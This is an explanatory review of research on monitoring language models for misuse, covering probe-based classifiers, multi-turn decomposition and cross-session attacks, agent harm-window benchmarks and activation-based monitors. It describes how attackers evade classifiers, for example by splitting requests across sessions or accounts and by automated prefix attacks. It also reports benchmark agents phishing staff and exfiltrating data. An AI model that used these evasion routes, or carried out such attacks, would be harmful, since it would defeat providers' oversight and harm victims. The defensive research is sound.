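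Their probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score for every token, with positive scores indicating that harm is more likely than not. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the system averages the scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Suppose the window covers four tokens with scores of −3, −2, 6 and −3. The third score alone corresponds to a 99.8% probability of harm. The average is −0.5, which corresponds to 38%, so with a threshold of 0 the spike does not trigger a flag. Scores of 3, 5, 6 and 4 would average 4.5 and trigger a flag. In the experiments, a window of about 16 tokens worked best during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

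The training also has to deal with labels that apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two study guides that begin with the same history of the harbour, of which only one goes on to reveal the murderer. Ordinary training would label the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push the probe towards a score of 50% for it. The researchers avoid this by weighting the loss at each position:

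w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The sum covers all positions s in the exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If a harmful guide has averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3, the last position receives 99.5% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty if it detects the ending. If a harmless guide had the same scores, the false alarm at the end would receive the same weight, and training would penalise it heavily. This weighting suits a monitor that checks text as the model writes it, because one false flag ends the answer.

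The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Removing the averaging, removing the weighted loss, or reading fewer layers made the results worse.

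The probe and the larger classifier also made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The test may underestimate the attack success rate, because an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the user had already received some of the harmful text.

### The final system

Anthropic's final version runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For these, it combines the two scores:

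z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, which is below a threshold of 0, so the answer continues. A low classifier score can therefore offset a mildly high probe score, but it would have to be much lower to offset a very high one.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The table compares all four designs, with costs relative to the old system's classifiers.

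| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The clearest result is that checking now requires much less computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers. A provider can therefore check every answer as the model writes it, while refusing only a tiny share of ordinary queries.

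The evidence on robustness is weaker, since one vulnerability is too few to show that the final system is better than the cascade. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate. If they were no more robust than the old system, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 20, again assuming independent queries. Anthropic also changed the test during the testing period, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the rewards for methods that worked on every question.

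Other developers have developed similar designs. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that scores every token using the protected model's own activations and sends flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for requests related to cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed such probes. They also combined a probe with a language model, which was consulted on about 8% of cases. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. The study covers only prompts, but its results are also relevant to how to average scores in a long answer.

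The Google researchers trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, some with an attack placed among large amounts of ordinary code. The way they combined the token scores made an enormous difference:

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
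| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging over a long text hides a short attack. Taking the highest point of a running average finds the attack but also picks up chance peaks, which become more common as the text gets longer. The third method, which also uses a more complex probe, largely avoids both problems. A monitor for study guides would face the same choice, because the ending may be one sentence in a hundred.

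Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of stories, the probe they selected for further tests missed 42.5% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a checker, missed 20.7%.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attacker has to get past the monitor and still get a correct answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on GPQA Diamond, and one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the other disguise reduced accuracy much less and attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it less.

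*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, supports this concern. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of harmless scientific questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%.

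Much of the difference arose because the weaker model often couldn't decode the cipher, so it never reached the question. Disguises that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, and accuracy fell further on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on questions about facts. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, the average loss was 40%, so disguise may still be a serious obstacle for complex work.

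For an attacker, though, the accuracy that remains matters more than the percentage lost to the disguise. Opus 4.6 answered disguised questions more accurately than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions undisguised. An attacker who moves to a stronger model can therefore get better answers despite the disguise.

Most of the jailbreaks in the study did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some elaborate ciphers got past them fairly often, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was an automated attack that searches for text to place in front of a question and leaves the question unchanged. It usually got past a deployed exchange classifier and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning by only about 2%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy any further.

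Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on this loss in a safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe enough to release. Their study covers only Claude models and uses harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous tasks, so the size of the loss may differ for other models and tasks. The advice still seems sound, because the protection shrinks as models improve. The loss may not occur at all in decomposition attacks. A reader who asks separately about the boathouse key, the dance and the left-handed guest uses ordinary language each time, so the model has nothing to decode and can answer each question as accurately as usual.

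## How can a monitor follow a harmful goal through a conversation?

A decomposition attack contains no encoded text to decipher, so a monitor can detect it only by reading the pieces together. Attacks spread over several turns often succeed where single prompts fail. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a defence for conversations, cites tests on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In those tests, human attackers who used several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of single-turn attacks below 10%.

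### Three scopes of observation

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish monitors by how much of the interaction they can read. A turn-level monitor reads the current request and reply, a session-level monitor reads the full history of one conversation, and a cross-session monitor reads several linked conversations together. Which scope is enough depends on how the attacker organises the harmful goal. The researchers identify four ways of doing this, and one attack can combine several:

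- **Escalation:** the attacker starts with something harmless and moves towards the goal, building on the model's earlier replies.
- **Strategy refinement:** the attacker keeps the same target and changes the approach after each reply.
- **Branching:** the attacker pursues one target in several conversations and uses what each reveals to steer the others.
- **Session splitting:** the attacker divides the target among separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere.

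A user can escalate requests or refine a strategy within one conversation, in which case a session-level monitor has all the evidence. If the user splits a harmful goal across sessions, no single conversation contains the whole goal.

In controlled experiments on escalation and strategy refinement, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that an attack's success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the goal across turns than on matched increases in conversation length or the number of queries. A monitor that grows stricter as a conversation gets longer would therefore rely on a weak signal and penalise innocent users who have a lot to ask. The researchers analysed branching and session splitting only in theory.

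Access to the whole conversation doesn't help if the monitor scores each turn separately and averages the results. Suppose the questions about the boathouse key, the dance and the left-handed guest each get a risk score of 0.1. Their average is 0.1, the same as for three unrelated questions about the novel. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that such averaging cannot be sufficient.

The monitor has to judge the turns together. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes an early attempt, in which a model fine-tuned on human-labelled conversations checks for malicious intent and warns the main model if it finds any. The paper reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success. Later work has concentrated on when the service should step in, which a warning about intent doesn't determine.

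### TurnGate: would this reply complete the harm?

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that checks each reply before the user sees it. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the latest question and the model's new reply. It then either passes the reply, or blocks it and ends the conversation. The service has to hold back the whole reply until TurnGate decides.

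The aim is to block at the first turn where sending the reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. Let xₜ be everything TurnGate reads at turn t, and let Suff(xₜ, g) equal 1 if that information is sufficient for the goal g, and 0 otherwise. The closing turn is

c = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

If the information never becomes sufficient, as in an innocent conversation, c is infinite. TurnGate isn't given g during use, so it has to learn from examples to recognize a closing turn.

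Which turn completes the harmful goal depends on the chatbot's replies as well as the user's questions. Suppose a reader already knows which characters in a novel had a key and which were at the dance, and now asks which are left-handed. If the chatbot names only the harbourmaster, the reader has the last clue. If it replies that the novel mentions several left-handed characters, the reader still has to guess. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot tell these cases apart.

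To train TurnGate, the researchers built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset. They began with 200 harmful and 200 innocent goals in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful goal, an automated attacker sent harmless-looking questions to GPT-5.2 and used the replies to choose its next questions. If GPT-5.2 refused or gave a useless answer, the attacker went back to an earlier point and tried another branch. After each reply, an evaluator model checked whether the attacker had enough information to reach the goal, and the conversation ended once it did. A different model then checked that the attacker had enough by that turn but not by the one before.

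The same program produced the innocent conversations by pursuing harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary, so that TurnGate couldn't succeed by reacting to alarming words. The dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 innocent conversations, with 20 for each goal. The researchers kept all conversations about a goal in the same part of the data, so the test used only goals that were absent from TurnGate's training data.

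TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned from individual turns labelled "pass" or "block", with more weight on the decisions that mattered most. Reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations followed, with these rewards:

| Decision | Before the closing turn | At the closing turn | In an innocent conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Penalty | Reward |
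| Block | Penalty, which can shrink as the closing turn approaches | Reward | Penalty |

During this stage, each decision also received a share of the rewards that came later in the conversation:

Aₜ = Rₜ + kAₜ₊₁

Here Rₜ is the adjusted reward at turn t, Aₜ is the value that training assigns to the decision, and k sets how much the later turns count.

### How well TurnGate works

The next table compares TurnGate with other monitors on the test conversations. "Missed" means that the monitor let the closing reply through.

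| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the closing turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and replies | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for whole conversations | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
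| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard missed nearly all the attacks, even when given the full conversation. More context therefore does little to help a classifier that detects only openly harmful content. The version trained on whole conversations missed the fewest attacks, but it never learned to tell when a conversation becomes dangerous, so it blocked far too many harmless ones.

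TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, about half of them before the closing turn. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by 20 percentage points. Early blocks accounted for about 13 of those points and blocks at the right turn for only 7, so the training made TurnGate more cautious as well as more precise. It still blocked one in six innocent conversations, though ordinary traffic would probably contain fewer conversations that look as suspicious as these.

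Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the candidate reply. The argument is sound, but the experiments don't measure how much the reply adds. All the trained versions read it, and the tests of GPT-5.2 with and without replies used different instructions. GPT-5.2 had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content when it read the replies, but whether the whole series was leading to a harmful goal when it read only the questions. The second instruction suits a decomposition attack much better. GPT-5.2 caught more attacks when it read only the questions, although it also blocked more innocent users.

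TurnGate also lost accuracy on subjects outside its training. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. When a version trained only on cybersecurity was tested on chemistry, it missed 41.2% of attacks and blocked 26.1% of innocent conversations, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for one trained on chemistry. TurnGate still outperformed the other monitors in both tests, and the researchers take the results as evidence that it follows the developing conversation and doesn't just rely on knowledge of one subject. But the large drop in accuracy suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the subject it was trained on.

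Attackers who can react to the monitor are harder to stop, and TurnGate often only slows them down. In a test against the live system, the automated attacker could back out of a blocked line of questioning and try another. It succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts per goal and just under 68% of the time with 25. With 25 attempts against a version of intention analysis adapted to conversations, it succeeded about 77% of the time.

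### The harm window

A chatbot's reply becomes harmful when the user acts on it, but an agent with tools can do the harm itself. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark around what the agent does. It has about 6,200 agent transcripts, including 1,164 decomposition attacks, half of which have harmless requests mixed in. Another 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material such as an email try to redirect the agent. The rest are harmless tasks and copies of attacks in which the agent refuses partway through. In the decomposition transcripts, a Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tool results, so no real system was involved.

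For each attack, the researchers define a harm window. It opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at X, the action that carries out the attacker's overall goal. Let f be the message at which the monitor's score first reaches its threshold, with f infinite if it never does. The objective is to choose the monitor and the threshold to

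maximise P(E ≤ f ≤ X | harmful) subject to P(f < ∞ | harmless) ≤ 0.1

In words, the monitor should place its first flag inside the window as often as possible, while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

In one example from the benchmark, a user leads an agent through the theft of a company's financial data. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
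|---|---|---|
| 1 | Begins a search for the company's staff website | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email designed to trick staff into revealing passwords | Early |
| 25 | Announces that it will send the email to staff | Timely (the window opens) |
| 44 | Saves the passwords that staff sent back | Timely |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Announces that it will send the financial data to an outsider | Timely |
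| 68 | Sends the data | Timely (the window closes) |
| 71 | Reports that the task is complete | Late |

Both boundaries are debatable. Many providers would want to stop the agent at message 14, but a flag there gets no credit because the draft has not yet harmed anyone. A flag at message 67, after staff have lost their passwords, gets as much credit as one at message 25.

### Good detection, poor timing

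Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. The table gives results on decomposition attacks for four of them, all using Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC (the same measure as AUROC) measures how well the scores separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but not when the score rises. The other two columns give the best results within the 10% limit on false positives, and may use different thresholds.

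| What the monitor does | AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores them | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

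Judging the agent's actions worked for both kinds of attack. On prompt injections, the monitor that read the conversation and judged the current action had an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing. Every injection transcript contains a malicious instruction, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction flags transcripts where the agent ignored it as well as those where the agent followed it.

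A monitor with no memory (first row) reached an AUC of 0.904, because many of these attacks include steps that look bad on their own, such as logging in with someone else's password. The boathouse question has no such step. Memory would probably matter much more on attacks made up entirely of innocent questions than it does here.

The timing results look worse still when the researchers set the thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, as a provider would have to. The third monitor in the table then raised its first flag inside the window in only 21.4% of attacks, and the fourth did so in 37.8%. The third monitor flagged another 74.0% of attacks early and 0.6% late, and it missed the remaining 4.0%. No monitor in this comparison flagged more than 3% of attacks late.

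Poor timing here therefore mostly means flagging too soon. In a review of 21 early flags, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were slightly late. The remaining flag had no basis.

If the service stops the agent automatically at the first flag, an early flag still prevents the harm, so the low timing scores do not mean that half the attacks would have succeeded. But if a person reviews each flag, the reviewer may see only a search and a draft email, and let the agent continue. The service then needs the monitor to flag the agent again when stronger evidence arrives, but the benchmark scores only the first flag. A provider that has to justify a block to the user has the same problem.

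Automatic blocking is also hard to justify at these error rates. When the limit on false positives was 2% instead of 10%, there was no usable threshold for five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two attack types, because the monitors gave too many harmless transcripts their highest score.

Even when the agent refused the first harmful step and the transcript ended there, the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks flagged 82% to 99% of transcripts on most models. It usually scored the refusal itself 8 or more out of 10, apparently because refusing to help with fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud. Such a flag could help a provider find malicious users, but it is useless for deciding whether to stop the agent. Monitors that judged the agent's action almost never flagged the refusal, though they had often flagged an earlier message.

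Rereading a conversation can also take a lot of computation. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each of 30 equally long messages, it processes the equivalent of 465 messages, unless it saves its earlier computation. On Qwen3.6 27B, asking the monitor to reason at length made its output 38 to 113 times longer and slightly lowered its AUC.

These results are somewhat uncertain. One model wrote all the attacks, knowing the harmful goal. A language model also chose the message where each harm window starts, and a model from another company chose the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts it labelled. The attacks were fixed, so the results don't show what a user could do by adapting to the monitor.

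### Stories told one picture at a time

Image generators have the same problem with sequences. For example, one panel of a comic about the novel might show the harbourmaster carrying a lamp to the boathouse, and the next might show the shipowner lying on its floor. Neither panel shows a murder, but a reader who sees both will understand that the harbourmaster murdered the shipowner.

For *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) adapted 55 hateful stories from internet forum posts into sequences of two to five image requests. Each request described an ordinary scene, but the full sequence expressed a slur or a hostile stereotype. They produced 330 versions by using two languages and three visual styles, then ran each version three times on five image models. The models completed 4,717 of the 4,950 attempted sequences. Human annotators judged that more than 80% of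 each model's completed sequences conveyed the hateful story, including 99.0% for GPT Image 2. Newer models conveyed the stories more reliably than their predecessors, probably because they keep characters and scenes more consistent.

Existing safety tools mostly check pictures one at a time. The best dedicated image-safety model detected 34.9% of the hateful picture sequences, and a strong general model that could interpret images detected 67.5%. Another monitor reads all the requests so far at each turn and can end the session before the next picture appears. It caught 97.3% of the hateful sequences and wrongly flagged 1.82% of harmless versions made with as few changes as possible. When the user supplied the first picture, it caught 92.6% and flagged no harmless sessions. Methods that looked only at the finished pictures caught at most 80.2%.

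The requests are easier to judge than the pictures because they describe each scene in words, and a short story has little room to hide its point. The researchers also wrote the stories in advance and did not adapt them to get past this monitor. The result is still encouraging because the harmless versions were so similar to the hateful ones. Stopping the last picture is more useful here than stopping the last clue in the novel, because the earlier panels may not convey anything hateful without it, whereas two of the three clues are enough for a reader to rule out most of the suspects.

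### Adding up changes in activations

A monitor can also follow a conversation through the model's activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measure how each new user message or tool result moves the agent's internal state. Their system, DART, reads the activation of the last token at one layer before and after each addition. If hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁ are these activations and u is a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, the score for that step is

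rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u

DART adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The intermediate states cancel out, so the total after step t is

Aₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

where h₀ is the state after the agent's initial instructions. The total therefore depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. DART relies on the agent's own state to carry the memory of the conversation, and uses the separate scores to find the message that contributed most.

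Ordinary work also moves the state, which can hide an attack. If each harmless step adds 0.05, forty of them add 2.0, while three attack steps that add 0.5 each add only 1.5. The researchers correct u so that the average harmless step scores zero, then remove the directions in which harmless steps vary most. Those directions mainly reflected ordinary features of the work, such as which tool the agent was using.

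On ASEval, a benchmark that hides harmful instructions in otherwise harmless tasks, DART caught 7% to 40% of attacks without the correction and 60% to 85% with it across six open models. On MT-AgentRisk, where the user splits a harmful task into acceptable-looking steps, DART caught every attack even without the correction, and adding the correction mainly reduced false alarms. The signal is unusually strong in this benchmark because every turn moves the attack forward.

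When DART raises an alarm, it flags the most suspicious message and adds a reminder that the requests are leading towards an unsafe result and that the agent should not continue, rather than stopping the agent itself. On MT-AgentRisk, this cut the attack success rate from 84% to 25%, while an earlier defence called ToolShield cut it to 55%. DART had detected all the attacks, so the remaining failures came from reminders that arrived too late or did not change what the agent did. False alarms averaged 12%, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent agreed to do fell by 8%, though a reminder disrupts an innocent user less than a block would.

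Like the probes on single prompts, DART may detect differences other than harm between its two sets of examples. It also needs access to the agent's activations, though it adds only 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step.

### Waiting for evidence or refusing early

The main argument for waiting is that attackers and innocent users often begin with the same questions. Suppose 10,000 readers ask who had a key to the boathouse, and one of them is trying to extract the ending. Refusing them all would stop that reader but turn away 9,999 others. A monitor with TurnGate's error rates would block about 1,660 innocent readers and miss the attacker about 18% of the time. Refusing everyone at once would be better only if one successful attack did more damage than about 47,000 wrongful refusals.

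That may be true of help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it is plainly false of a novel's ending. The figure also depends on how good the later check is. If an adaptive attacker succeeds 68% of the time, the break-even point falls to about 12,000, so a weak monitor is a reason to refuse earlier.

Another problem with waiting is that nobody knows exactly where the closing turn is. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can vary with what the attacker already knows. An attacker who already has some of the necessary information needs less from the model, so a monitor that waits until the conversation contains all of it will act too late. Some of TurnGate's early blocks may therefore be more useful than their score suggests.

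*Cognitive Firewall* runs most of its checks before the main model answers. A separate model checks the user's intent, any claims about the user's role and the consistency of the conversation, and a further check covers the answer. The early checks can stop a request before the main model produces anything harmful, but they can also block a request that it would have answered too vaguely to cause harm.

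At an early turn, a model has other options besides refusing or answering in full. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes training the model itself on the intermediate turns that support a later attack, using rewritten replies that differ from those for openly harmful turns. Including these turns reduced attack success more than training without them, and the model's general abilities stayed strong. A chatbot could likewise answer the boathouse question in general terms, which would delay the closing turn without accusing the reader of anything.

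A provider can require much less evidence of harmful intent to stop an agent from taking an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or moving money, than to stop it from searching public websites. A blocked user can still open a new conversation, where a session-level monitor will have no record of the earlier questions.

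## What if the pieces arrive in separate sessions or from separate accounts?

A reader could ask about the boathouse key on Monday, the dance on Wednesday and the left-handed guest on Friday, in separate conversations. TurnGate would have only one of these questions to analyze in each conversation. If the reader also changed accounts each time, no single account's history would contain all three questions, even if the provider kept every customer's full history.

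### What a guarded model adds for an attacker

An attacker can often download an open model, remove its safety training and ask it directly. A guarded commercial model adds to the danger only where it can do something the open model cannot. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call this difference misuse uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

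Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes with the strong, guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly. In a decomposition attack, the weak model splits up the task, the strong model answers the pieces, and the weak model combines the answers.

Measuring uplift requires questions that the guarded model refuses and the weak model gets wrong. Existing tests were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates, and then applied three filters:

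- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Safety-trained Claude models had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 biology questions passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly answered 1.3% of these questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Decomposition raised this to 45.3%, or to 50.6% when the attacker's weak model had extra training in splitting questions. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, went from 3.0% to between 41.6% and 46.0% under decomposition.

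The rise from 1.3% to about 50% is larger than the uplift. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%, and the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, scored about that. By the formula, GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 26 percentage points. It added less for attackers with better open models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, and Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way. An uplift figure therefore applies to a particular pair of models at a particular time. This one also comes from 50 questions whose answers the researchers checked only by agreement among models.

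### Agents that forget each step

DecompBench, the agent benchmark from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tests the same idea. It clears the agent's conversation history after every subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for each one.

The researchers catalogued 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. They also wrote 101 templates for harmful goals in eight categories, including data theft and financial crime. Each template is a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Software filled in the steps with actions from the catalogue, and GPT-4o turned the results into task descriptions. Each complete task had to be harmful, need several dependent steps, split into harmless-looking subtasks, and be too hard for a weak unguarded model. To check the last condition, the researchers tested a Llama 3.1 8B model without refusal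 training on all 253 tasks, and it completed none.

Seven other models then attempted each task, first whole and then in pieces. They included GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026.

| Result | Whole task | Separate subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six models: tasks with a refusal | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Six models: tasks completed | At most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: tasks with a refusal | 23.8% | 1.8% |
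| Qwen3-Coder-30B: tasks completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Safety behaviour explains few of the remaining failures. The agent's mistakes with the tools caused between 67.9% and 97.2% of them, depending on the model. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these tasks, although GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to overthinking.

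In DecompBench, all the subtasks change the same files and databases, so whoever runs those systems has a record that connects the subtasks. This could help a defender. In a chat attack, someone can ask three questions about a novel and combine the answers on paper, which leaves no such record.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the pieces also become more useful as models improve. They compare a real model with an ideal one that perfectly reproduces the answers in its training data. If an attacker combines k answers, the chance of a harmful result differs between the two models by at most √(kΔ/2), where Δ measures how far the real model's predictions fall short of the ideal. If the training data contain the ingredients of a harmful plan, a more accurate model must come closer to supplying them. The bound is probably loose in practice because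 Δ covers whole answers. With five pieces, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible difference, once Δ reaches 0.4.

In their more informative experiment, they split 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions each and changed only the model that answered. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, judges tended to find the combined answers from larger models more useful for the harmful goal. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% of the questions and partly refused another 19.2%, but a partial refusal can still give the attacker usable information.

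### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

If the attacker stays with one account, the provider can keep a record across sessions. The simplest record is a window of the user's latest prompts, but an attacker can push the important ones out of it with harmless questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts instead, however old they are. It works in four steps:

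1. A classifier gives each prompt a harmfulness score without looking at the others.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the saved prompts, from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user has a harmful purpose.
4. If it decides that the user does, the service refuses that user's later requests.

Here is a small version with invented scores and room for three prompts:

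| Order | Question | Score | In a window of the last three? | In the buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who had a key to the boathouse? | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 2 | When does the story take place? | 0.1 | No | No |
| 3 | Who was at the dance at midnight? | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | How long is chapter two? | 0.1 | No | No |
| 5 | Which guests are left-handed? | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Who designed the cover? | 0.1 | Yes | No |
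| 7 | Is there an audiobook? | 0.1 | Yes | No |

The window holds one clue and two irrelevant questions, while the buffer holds all three clues. The buffer works only if the clues score at least slightly higher than the irrelevant questions. If the boathouse question also scored 0.1, the buffer would probably lose it too.

That condition is hard to meet because pieces of a decomposed request score much like ordinary prompts. A version of Llama Guard 3 trained on this type of attack had an AUC of 0.76 on single pieces, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks. Adding the buffer raised the 0.76 only to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, which was better at reasoning over a list of prompts, improved from 0.71 to 0.86 with the buffer.

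The next table shows the share of flags that are correct (precision) when the threshold is low enough for the monitor to catch 90% of what it should (90% recall).

| Share of an attacker's prompts that are harmful | Precision when judging prompts separately | Precision with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
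| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Padding ruins the prompt-by-prompt check but hardly affects the buffer. Still, more than four in five of the buffer's flags are wrong in every row. The paper calls this share a false-positive rate, though that is not the term's usual meaning. Attackers are probably rarer on a real service than in this test, which would make an even larger share of the flags wrong. A provider might use such a buffer to choose accounts for closer review, but these results hardly justify using it to block people.

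### Searching old sessions for the same purpose

The buffer discards any prompt that looks harmless, so it could discard every prompt in a careful decomposition. Liao and colleagues instead search past queries for ones that may serve the same purpose as the new one. A small model turns each query into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the stored queries whose numbers are most similar to the new query's. A language model then reads the new query with the retrieved ones, infers their common task and judges whether that task is harmful.

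Ordinary search models do this job poorly because they match topics and wording. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and those questions share little of either. The researchers therefore trained their search model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, on pairs of questions from the same hidden task, so that it places such pairs close together and questions from different tasks further apart.

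In tests with reworded questions, IntentAlign-MiniLM's top ten results included 64.9% of the other pieces of the same task. The best competing model, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, found 58.8%. When Llama 3.1 8B classified each question alongside one similar question retrieved by the search, it flagged 49.5% of the questions from harmful tasks. With five retrieved questions it flagged 76.5%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. Using five pieces chosen at random from the same task instead gave almost the same recall, 77.5%, so better search alone might not improve this result much.

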